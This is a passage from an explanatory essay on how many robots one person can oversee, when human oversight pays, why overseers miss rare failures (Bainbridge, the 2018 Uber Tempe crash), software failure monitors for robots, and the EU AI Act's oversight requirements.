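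The amount of maintenance a machine needs depends mainly on how many hours it runs, how harsh its surroundings are and how far away the mechanic is. If better software puts more Waymo cars on the road for more hours a day, the company may need to hire mechanics for its depots even as it needs fewer remote assistants.

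## How many robots can one person oversee, and when does it pay?

A robot that still needs help saves labour only if each helper can look after several robots. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can oversee at once, has a theoretical limit that is easy to calculate. People fall well short of it in practice, partly because several robots often need help at the same time.

### The theoretical limit

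Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the limit from two measurements. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = 1 + NT/IT

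If a robot works alone for 240 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, one person can oversee at most 243/3, or 81, robots. While the person helps one of them, the other 80 keep working. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can drive only one.

Doubling the time alone to 480 minutes or halving the help to 90 seconds would raise the limit to 161. But improving one of these times can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot instructed in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but each instruction could take so long to write that the person would oversee fewer robots. Slowing a robot down also lengthens the time before it gets stuck, but the robot usually gets less done.

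### Why people manage fewer robots

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. In reality, robots sometimes queue for help and at other times the person has nothing to do. The table shows the effect on one person working alone, if the times follow exponential distributions with averages of 240 and 3 minutes.

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working, on average |
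|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 1 minute | 20 |
| 40 | 49% | 3 minutes | 39 |
| 60 | 72% | 7 minutes | 58 |
| 81 | 92% | 20 minutes | 74 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 58 minutes | 80 |

With 81 robots, the person is still idle 8% of the time, but each robot that needs help waits 20 minutes on average. To keep the average wait under three minutes, an employer could assign each person at most about 40 robots, half the theoretical limit.

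A team that shares its requests, as Waymo's pool of assistants does, does much better. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many people they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies it to driverless cars. If N people are on duty and A of them are busy on average, the chance that a request has to wait is X/(X + S), where X is (A^N/N!) × N/(N − A) and S is the sum of A^k/k! for k from 0 to N − 1. For 1,000 of the robots in the example, A is about 12.3. With 25 people on duty, each person still has 40 robots, but only about one request in a thousand has to wait. With 15 people, more than a third would wait, though usually for only a minute or so.

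Helping each robot also takes longer when one person oversees more of them. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Software can choose the robot, but not always well. In their example, a security system shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, which in a storm would often be waving trees. The person must then work out what has happened to the robot, which Olsen and Goodrich think is probably the largest obstacle to a high fan-out. If working this out added two minutes to each three-minute interaction, the limit would fall from 81 to 49.

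People also step in before a robot needs them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. The overestimate grows as the person's estimate moves further from what the robot can do. For example, if a supervisor trusted the 240-minute robot for only 30 minutes and then spent three minutes checking it, the limit would be 11 robots.

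Fatigue further lowers the number of robots one person can oversee. *From One to Many* (2024) reports that people interacting with a robot swarm found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Companies that run driverless cars schedule breaks for their remote staff. May Mobility, which replied to Senator Markey's questions, requires ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Covering those breaks takes about 13% more people.

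### Measurements from robots and fleets

Drone timings suggest that one person can oversee about ten drones. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots supervising inspection drones and found that each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. About half the time, the drone was taking off after charging and needed only five seconds of attention. Other tasks took between 38 and 51 seconds. These times imply a limit of 9 to 12 drones per pilot, close to the 8 to 12 robots reported in earlier work cited by *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

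Robots that handle objects may need less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how often a robot needed rescuing while it practised four tasks. Ten such robots would take up 9% to 31% of one person's time, which implies that one person could oversee at most 32 to 117 robots, depending on the task. But the researchers timed only one robot at a time, and averages don't show how often several would need help at once.

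*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a test in which one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects through clutter. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes when done one at a time. But the robots succeeded slightly less often, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

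One person can oversee far fewer vehicles if they have to drive them. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that one remote driver for every two lorries would keep the average wait under 20 minutes. Losses from delays rose steeply once there were fewer than six drivers for ten lorries. The method of control also affects waiting times. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past roadworks. Waits grew with the number of requests, and were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

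Robotaxi companies employ about one remote assistant for every few dozen cars. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports one for every 43 cars, including the senior staff who deal with collisions. The Chinese company Pony AI expected to have one for every 30 by the end of 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). These staffing levels do not show the most cars one person could oversee, because an assistant with 43 cars might be busy all day or hardly at all. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the companies keep the rate of help requests secret. Serve Robotics, whose delivery robots use pavements, publishes neither its rate of remote assistance nor its ratio of supervisors to robots, according to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot*.

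### When many robots need help at once

All these limits assume that robots get into difficulty independently. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, routine requests keep about 12 people busy, so 25 would normally be ample. If a shared failure, such as a network fault, stalled 300 robots at once, they would need 900 minutes of help in total. Routine help for the other 700 would still occupy about nine people, so the remaining 16 would likely take nearly an hour to clear the backlog. To clear it in five minutes, the company would need 180 people, about 168 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo's assistants faced this kind of surge during the San Francisco power cut.

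Goodall gives a more extreme example, in which every car in the United States is driverless. If each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. Waymo's test cars disengaged at that rate in California in 2018. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency required people to drive all of them remotely, there would be almost eight cars for every operator in the country.

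*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) works out how to staff a remote centre when requests arrive in batches. If requests arrive one at a time, a large team needs only modestly more people than are busy on average. If they arrive in large batches, the number of staff must grow in proportion to the batch size. Staffing also depends on what service the company considers adequate. Having someone start on a batch immediately requires far fewer people than giving every request in it immediate attention, which would take at least 300 people in the example.

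Daw and colleagues instead considered batches sent by a single car. When the car met something confusing, it would simulate many possible next moments and send each to a different person, so that an answer was ready for whatever happened. They calculated that even this method would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

A company can also reduce the work that a surge creates. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that sending one command to many robots cuts the time a person spends on each. If the 300 stalled robots fell into ten groups of 30, each with a single shared problem, ten people could free them all in about three minutes, though a wrong command would affect 30 robots instead of one. Zoox's letter to Markey describes putting fewer robotaxis into service when remote staff are overloaded. That helps when requests rise gradually, but it is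 too late once 300 robots have stalled.

The surge is much less serious if the robots can stop safely. If 25 people deal only with the backlog, the 300 robots lose about 100 robot-hours in total. For warehouse robots that each bring in $10 an hour, the delay costs about $1,000, which would not justify hiring 155 more people. But if the robots are drones with ten minutes of battery left and no way to land unaided, the team can save only about 80 of them. A company therefore needs to staff for the worst few minutes, rather than for ordinary days, only when its robots can't stop safely.

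Companies that run driverless cars rely heavily on the cars to stop safely if staff cannot respond. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes a car can get off the road without human guidance. The objection is strongest in a large emergency, because whatever confuses the cars may also block the places where they would pull over.

### A test of whether oversight pays

Oversight pays when:

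wage ÷ robots per person < failure rate × share of loss averted × loss per failure

Oversight pays when it prevents more in losses than it costs, with both measured in dollars per robot-hour. If a person earns $40 an hour and oversees 20 robots, oversight costs $2 per robot-hour. Suppose each failure would cause a $1,000 loss and the person prevents half of it. Oversight then saves $2.50 per robot-hour if there is one failure every 200 robot-hours, which is more than it costs, but only $1.25 if there is one every 400. It breaks even at one failure every 250 robot-hours.

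The wage in this test should include training, breaks and equipment. The share of losses that oversight prevents is harder to estimate. Help that arrives after 20 minutes may prevent nothing, and a person whose attention has lapsed may not notice the failure.

The failure rate can also change how many robots one person can oversee. If failures become half as common, one person may be able to oversee 40 robots instead of 20. Oversight then costs $1 per robot-hour and pays even if a robot fails only once every 400 hours. Costs can fall this way when people only answer requests for help. Three minutes of help costs $2 in wages, plus a share of the time staff spend waiting for the next request. But someone who must watch the same 20 robots continuously costs $2 per robot-hour even if nothing goes wrong. As robots become more reliable, companies therefore have a strong reason to switch from watching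 them to answering requests, but this is sensible only if the robots can detect their own failures.

Pony AI's results show how much depends on wages. The company said its newest robotaxis had broken even per vehicle in Guangzhou by late 2025, counting the cost of remote assistance. Each car brought in 299 yuan (about $42) a day. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) reports that the cars were profitable per vehicle in two cities by March 2026, though the company as a whole was still losing money. At $40 an hour, one assistant for every 30 cars would cost about $21 per car over a 16-hour day, half of that daily revenue. An American company would probably need higher fares or fewer requests for help to make the same arrangement pay.

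Very large losses can justify oversight even when they are rare. Suppose a robot in a chemical plant causes a $50 million accident once every 10 million hours. The expected loss is $5 per robot-hour, so a person who averts half of it is worth $2.50 per robot-hour, the same as with the $1,000 failure every 200 hours.

But such a low accident rate is very hard to verify. A thousand robots working day and night would need almost three and a half years without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that accidents happen no more than once in 10 million hours. After one year without an accident, the true rate could still be more than three times as high. A company may also be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid an accident that would bankrupt it. It may not count harm to other people, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance, so oversight can be worthwhile for the public even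 when it loses the company money.

### Three ways to spend the money

A company whose robots fail too often can buy better robots, simplify the workplace or pay for more human help. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes races that show how the first two options affect fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. In each race, eight people competed for cash prizes by directing simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number that were active.

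| Type of robot | Cluttered maze | Fewer obstacles | Cluttered maze, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better robots made the biggest difference. Clearing some of the obstacles helped the best robots far more than the others, which suggests that a company may gain most from improving the robots and the workplace together. People had to scroll on the small screen, so a better display is a cheap way for a company to get more from its current staff. But the simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so people probably trusted them more than they would real ones.

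The economist David Autor, who applied Polanyi's paradox to employment, calls simplifying a workplace "environmental control". For example, the Kiva robots in Amazon's warehouses carry whole shelves to workers, who pick out the goods, instead of searching the aisles for particular items. Autor also argues that Google's early self-driving cars were less adaptable than they looked, because they depended on detailed maps that people had prepared.

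The cost test can be used to compare the three options. Suppose a company has 20 robots that each run for 6,000 hours a year. With one $1,000 failure every 200 hours, the robots lose the company $600,000 a year:

- **A person on call** costs $240,000 a year and averts half the loss, so the company gains $60,000.
- **Better robots** that fail half as often avert the same $300,000. They are worth buying if they cost less than $15,000 a year extra for each robot.
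- **A simpler workplace** that halves the failures also averts $300,000. If the changes cost $500,000 and last five years, the company gains $200,000 a year.

These gains cannot be added together, because the robots fail only once every 400 hours after the company simplifies the workplace. The person would then prevent $150,000 a year in losses but cost $240,000, so employing them would lose money unless they could also oversee robots elsewhere.

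The best choice also depends on how long the work will last and how many sites it covers. A new layout suits a warehouse that will do the same job for years, but it has to be built again at every site, while better software can be copied to every robot. A person can start almost at once and is often the only option in homes or streets that the company does not control.

Human help can also lead to better robots. Motional told Markey in a letter that it can use paths reviewed by its remote staff as training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects, the share fell to about 6%. Motional didn't give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear how much labour this saved. But the drop shows why a company might start with people on call, find out which problems are most common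 and then pay to fix those.

### The last human step

Even when machines do most of a job, the remaining human step can limit the whole job. The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production as a series of steps in which one failure can ruin the product. The paper is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version of the model, the steps' chances of success multiply, as they do in a robot's 50-step job.

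Suppose a $1,000 product takes ten steps, and a person does the last one. If each of the other nine steps succeeds 90% of the time, training the person to succeed 99% of the time instead of 90% adds about $35 to the expected value of each product. If machines raise the other nine steps to 99%, the same training adds about $82, so better machines make a careful worker more valuable.

Weak-link models of economic growth apply similar reasoning to an economy's output. If a job takes ten hours and machines speed up nine of them 100-fold, the job still takes about an hour and five minutes. Even infinitely fast machines could not get it below an hour, so output per worker could rise at most tenfold. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve may therefore hold back growth, however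 well machines do everything else.

Even when production depends on a task that only people can do, those people may not earn high wages. If a warehouse needs ten people to clear jams and a thousand former pickers can do the work, the employer has little reason to pay more. Workers benefit most when the task requires a skill few people have, or when cheaper production increases sales enough to create many more of these jobs.

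The main objection to both models is that companies can redesign the process to remove the difficult step. Dockworkers used to load sacks, barrels and crates of every shape onto ships by hand, a job that would still be hard for a robot. Shipping companies eliminated most of this handling on the docks by putting the goods in standard containers that a crane could lift. Checks and second attempts also weaken the O-ring argument, because a failed step need not ruin the product if someone catches it in time.

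This objection is strong for new factories and warehouses, where engineers can design the building, product and machines together. It is weaker for repairs, old buildings and private homes, where the work has to fit whatever is already there. People will probably keep doing some of the steps longest in those places, which supports Timothy B. Lee's expectation that they will still be needed up telephone poles and under floors. There is less reason to expect them to remain on new production lines.

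### What happens to jobs

Factories that adopt robots often employ more people afterwards. Imnovation describes a study co-written by Ainhoa Urtasun of the Public University of Navarre, which found that American plants that adopted robots advertised about 150% more jobs. Their workforces grew by 15% compared with those of competitors that hadn't automated. This doesn't prove that the robots created the jobs, because a plant that is already growing has more reason to buy robots. Some of the new jobs may also have come at the expense of competitors. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots gained jobs, while non-adopters lost them.

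Studies of whole regions cover the people and firms that lose from robots as well as those that gain. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. This is better evidence about overall employment than the growth of individual plants, though it covers an earlier generation of robots, used mostly in manufacturing.

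Maintenance and oversight jobs are unlikely to replace most of the work that robots take over. A company would need about 105 employees to keep 25 people on duty day and night for the fleet of 1,000 robots. If the robots broke down every 500 hours, as in the earlier repair example, it would also need about 17 technicians. Working day and night at a third of human speed, the robots would do the work of nearly 1,400 full-time employees. The 122 new jobs equal about 9% of that, not counting the people who make the robots. If the company still ended up with more employees, most of the extra jobs would have to come from higher output.

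For more capable machines, we have only forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at many mental and physical tasks. The experts expected the share of Americans in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. They expected the economy to grow by around 4% a year. They disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

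## Does a human overseer catch the failures that matter?

Oversight is worthwhile only if the overseer prevents enough of the losses that failures would cause. People prevent fewer than designers expect when their job is to watch a machine that almost always works. They do better when an alarm alerts them, they have stayed in practice, and the machine can safely wait for them to respond.

### Bainbridge's ironies

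Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves people with the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, but they no longer get the practice either job requires.

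Operators who spend years monitoring an automated plant can lose the skill to control it by hand. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who is out of practice may overcorrect like a novice, making the output swing back and forth. Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Yet they have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would never have that experience.

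Operators also lose track of what a plant is doing when a computer runs it. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems effectively. Bainbridge cited experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm must do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. A person also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because the computer makes them faster and takes more into account. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their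 operators get the least practice.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence on lost skill supports Bainbridge only in part. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Manual skill may therefore last longer than Bainbridge feared, but diagnosis is often the harder part of handling a rare failure.

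Drivers show the overcorrection that Bainbridge described. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that people in a driving simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving, though drivers can take hold of the wheel much sooner. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, but the slowest took nearly 26. A car at that speed travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds.

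People respond faster in an emergency, but *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that long passive monitoring slows their reactions and makes a crash more likely when the automation fails. Drivers must also take over within the time available, called the time budget, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews takeover time and time budget together. A quick takeover can still be a bad one, so *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) scored the quality of each takeover as well as the reaction time, in nine combinations of traffic and side task.

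Bainbridge overstated the decline in attention. In Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to report the 12 double steps it made every half hour. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. The decline was substantial, but they still caught nearly three-quarters. However, the double steps came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a good robot fails.

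Research on remote operators has focused more on workload and waiting times than on missed failures, so much of the argument about these operators relies on evidence from drivers and pilots. Fatigue from long periods of monitoring matters less for staff who only answer requests. Bainbridge's point about lost context probably matters more, because a remote assistant starts each request knowing almost nothing about the scene and may answer within seconds. That could help explain why a Waymo assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

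### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one employee at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
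|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
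| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

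Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in during the pause, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Assuming the brakes responded instantly, braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to a roughly estimated 18 miles an hour.

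The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, so attention had lapsed well before Mackworth's half-hour mark. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. Misplaced trust in the car is a more likely explanation, since the operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

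Uber had removed several protections. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A driver is unlikely to watch television beside a colleague, even one whose job is not to supervise.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while it was driving the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

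The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. We can't tell from one crash how often overseers fail, and streaming a show is an unusually blatant lapse. But Uber had already caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, although supervisors seldom checked the videos from the cars. Uber could have expected more lapses, yet it relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency.

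### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured a similar effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

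The same thing can happen to the benefit of having a person watch robots. As robots improve, failures become rarer, and the share that the person catches in time may fall too. If an overseer who prevents half of the losses breaks even at one failure every 250 robot-hours, one who prevents only a quarter would need a failure every 125 robot-hours to break even.

Better machines are still safer overall. In the tool experiment, missed tools fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred images. The danger is that a company measures how well its overseers perform during early trials, when failures are common, and then relies on that figure once failures are rare.

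Airports try to keep baggage screeners alert by inserting fake images of weapons into their scans. A robot company could add recorded failures to the scenes its staff review. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the real system fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

### Giving people a job they can do

The most common approach is to call people only when a robot needs help, so they don't have to watch machines that are working. But the robot has to detect the problem in time, and Uber's software sounded its alert only a fifth of a second before impact. The person also needs context, so the request should include a recording of the last few seconds and an explanation of what the robot was trying to do.

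Shorter watches help when people must keep watching. Mackworth found that when people alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour off, their performance did not decline as it did for people who watched without these breaks. A company that follows this pattern needs twice as many people unless they can do other work between watches. Shorter watches would probably have made little difference in Tempe, where the operator was distracted from early in the drive.

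Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills by having them control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or else practise on a simulator. A robot company could have its remote staff teleoperate robots for part of the day. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways to diagnose problems. Operators may welcome the practice. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

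A safe stop gives people time, which is often what they need most. Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the machine can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If danger develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no automatic response is reliable enough to prevent an unacceptable accident, nobody should build the machine. By this standard, Uber's car should have braked without first waiting one second for its operator.

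People solve problems much better when they aren't rushed. Engineers could spend more than a year on the Curiosity rover's faulty drill because the delay put nothing in danger.

Machines should also make their faults obvious. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Similarly, a robot that learns to compensate smoothly for a failing knee may look healthy until a second joint fails, so its software should report the damage as soon as the robot starts compensating.

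### Software that watches for failure

A runtime failure monitor is a program that estimates whether a robot's current attempt at a task is going wrong. It can stop the robot or call a person, and its monitoring doesn't lapse from boredom as a human overseer's can. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built one with two parts.

The first part is a detector that gives each camera image a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on recordings of successful and failed attempts. They labelled every image from a successful attempt 0, and labelled the images from a failed attempt with values that rose steadily from 0 to 1. This meant they didn't have to mark the exact moment each attempt went wrong, and it kept the detector from treating the normal-looking start of a failed attempt as a failure.

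The second part is a predictor that takes the current scene and the movements the robot is about to make, and predicts how the scene will look to the detector afterwards. The detector's scoring network then rates that prediction, which can reveal a bad grasp before the gripper closes.

The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using separate successful attempts, and let them vary during a task because some stages, such as grasping, look riskier even when nothing is wrong. They could also require both scores to cross their thresholds, which reduces false alarms but misses more failures. The table shows one set of simulated tests of two robot policies, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.

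| Robot policy | Alarm needs | Failures caught | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Either part | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| OpenVLA | Both parts | 41 of 75 (55%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| π0 | Either part | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| π0 | Both parts | 38 of 60 (63%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |

On a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so guessing would score 50%. The monitor's score fell to 68% on simulated tasks that it had not been trained on. Monitors, like the robots they watch, are therefore less reliable on unfamiliar work, which is where people most need them. The real-robot tests recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so they do not show how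 many failures an alarm would have prevented.

Software monitors also struggle when failures are rare. In these simulated tests, at least 40% of attempts failed. Suppose a robot fails only 1% of the time and the monitor is as accurate as it was with π0. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch eight or nine of the ten failures and raise 33 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would be false. At the accuracy it had with OpenVLA, it would catch eight failures and raise 277 false alarms. Anyone who answered those alarms would soon learn to dismiss them, much as an operator learns to trust a reliable car. To be useful, a reliable robot's monitor needs a false-alarm rate far below 3%, or a second check that is practical to run on every alarm.

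Agia's monitor looks for erratic plans and lack of progress. In a small test with a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. The check for erratic plans caught eight of the failures on its own, and the progress check caught nine. But a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. The progress check also relied on a general AI model that took about 14 seconds to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is about to hit someone.

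Developers can use similar signals to prevent failures as well as report them. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a robot policy's internal state differs measurably between attempts that are going well and those that have started to fail. They added a small network that adjusts this state when it resembles a failure, which raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 49.5% to 60.5%. If this works more widely, robots will pass fewer failures to people, but the remaining failures may be more unusual.

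### When intervention makes things worse

An overseer can turn a small fault into a large one. Bainbridge writes that an out-of-practice operator who overcorrects may be unable to tell whether the plant or their own last action caused the problem. Bainbridge also cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

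Sudden takeovers carry risks too. The NTSB describes an earlier incident in which an oncoming vehicle entered an Uber test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That may still have been better than not intervening, which could have led to a head-on collision. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin is a clearer case of human help causing harm, because the car had already stopped correctly.

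Expecting someone to intervene can also do harm. Uber's software delayed its braking partly to give the operator a chance to act. If engineers count a person as a safety device, they may remove or weaken other protections, and the machine can end up less safe than with nobody on board. Engineers can guard against this by testing the machine's emergency responses on the assumption that the person does nothing.

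These cases suggest limiting what people can do in a hurry. It is usually safe to let anyone stop a warehouse arm, because a needless stop does little harm. Overriding a robot that has stopped itself should require more time and better information, and perhaps a second opinion.

### What a person still adds

An automated monitor learns from past attempts, so it can miss a danger that looks like nothing in its training data. A person who sees smoke, a crying child or police officers waving their arms can draw on knowledge from far outside robotics, though AI models with broad training are narrowing this advantage. A person's mistakes are also less likely to match the robot's, whereas a monitor that learned from the same recordings as the robot may misjudge the same strange scene. This second benefit disappears if the person accepts whatever the robot suggests.

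People on site can also smell a burning motor, free a trapped hand or pull out a plastic strap, none of which a remote monitor can do.

A person can also take responsibility. Bainbridge expected people to remain in some high-risk systems because the public would not accept the systems without them. But making someone responsible doesn't ensure that they can prevent an accident. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had removed the second employee and turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but the operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

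## When does the law require a human?

Laws on automated machines divide responsibility between people and companies in different ways. A rule can require someone to be present, reachable, able to stop the machine, or legally responsible for what it does. Newer rules tend to let people work farther from the machine and hold a company responsible instead.

| Rule | Must a person be present? | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
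|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | A remote supervisor can stop the machine or move it to safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| California's driverless vehicle rules | Only in early testing | Staff answer emergency services within 30 seconds | In force |
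| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on the vehicle | A company answers for how the vehicle drives | Passed in 2024, full start planned for late 2027 |
| US drone rules, Part 107 | Yes, within sight of the drone | A pilot flies one drone at a time | In force, with new rules for longer flights under review |
| EU and US airliner rules | Yes, two pilots | Pilots fly and check each other | In force |

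### Europe's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

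Article 14 covers only robots whose AI is high-risk. In the Act as passed in 2024, the AI in a machine is high-risk if it performs a safety function and EU product law requires an outside body to check the machine before sale. A robot that uses learned AI to fold laundry but a conventional sensor to stop near people would probably not count as high-risk. Cars and aircraft have their own laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

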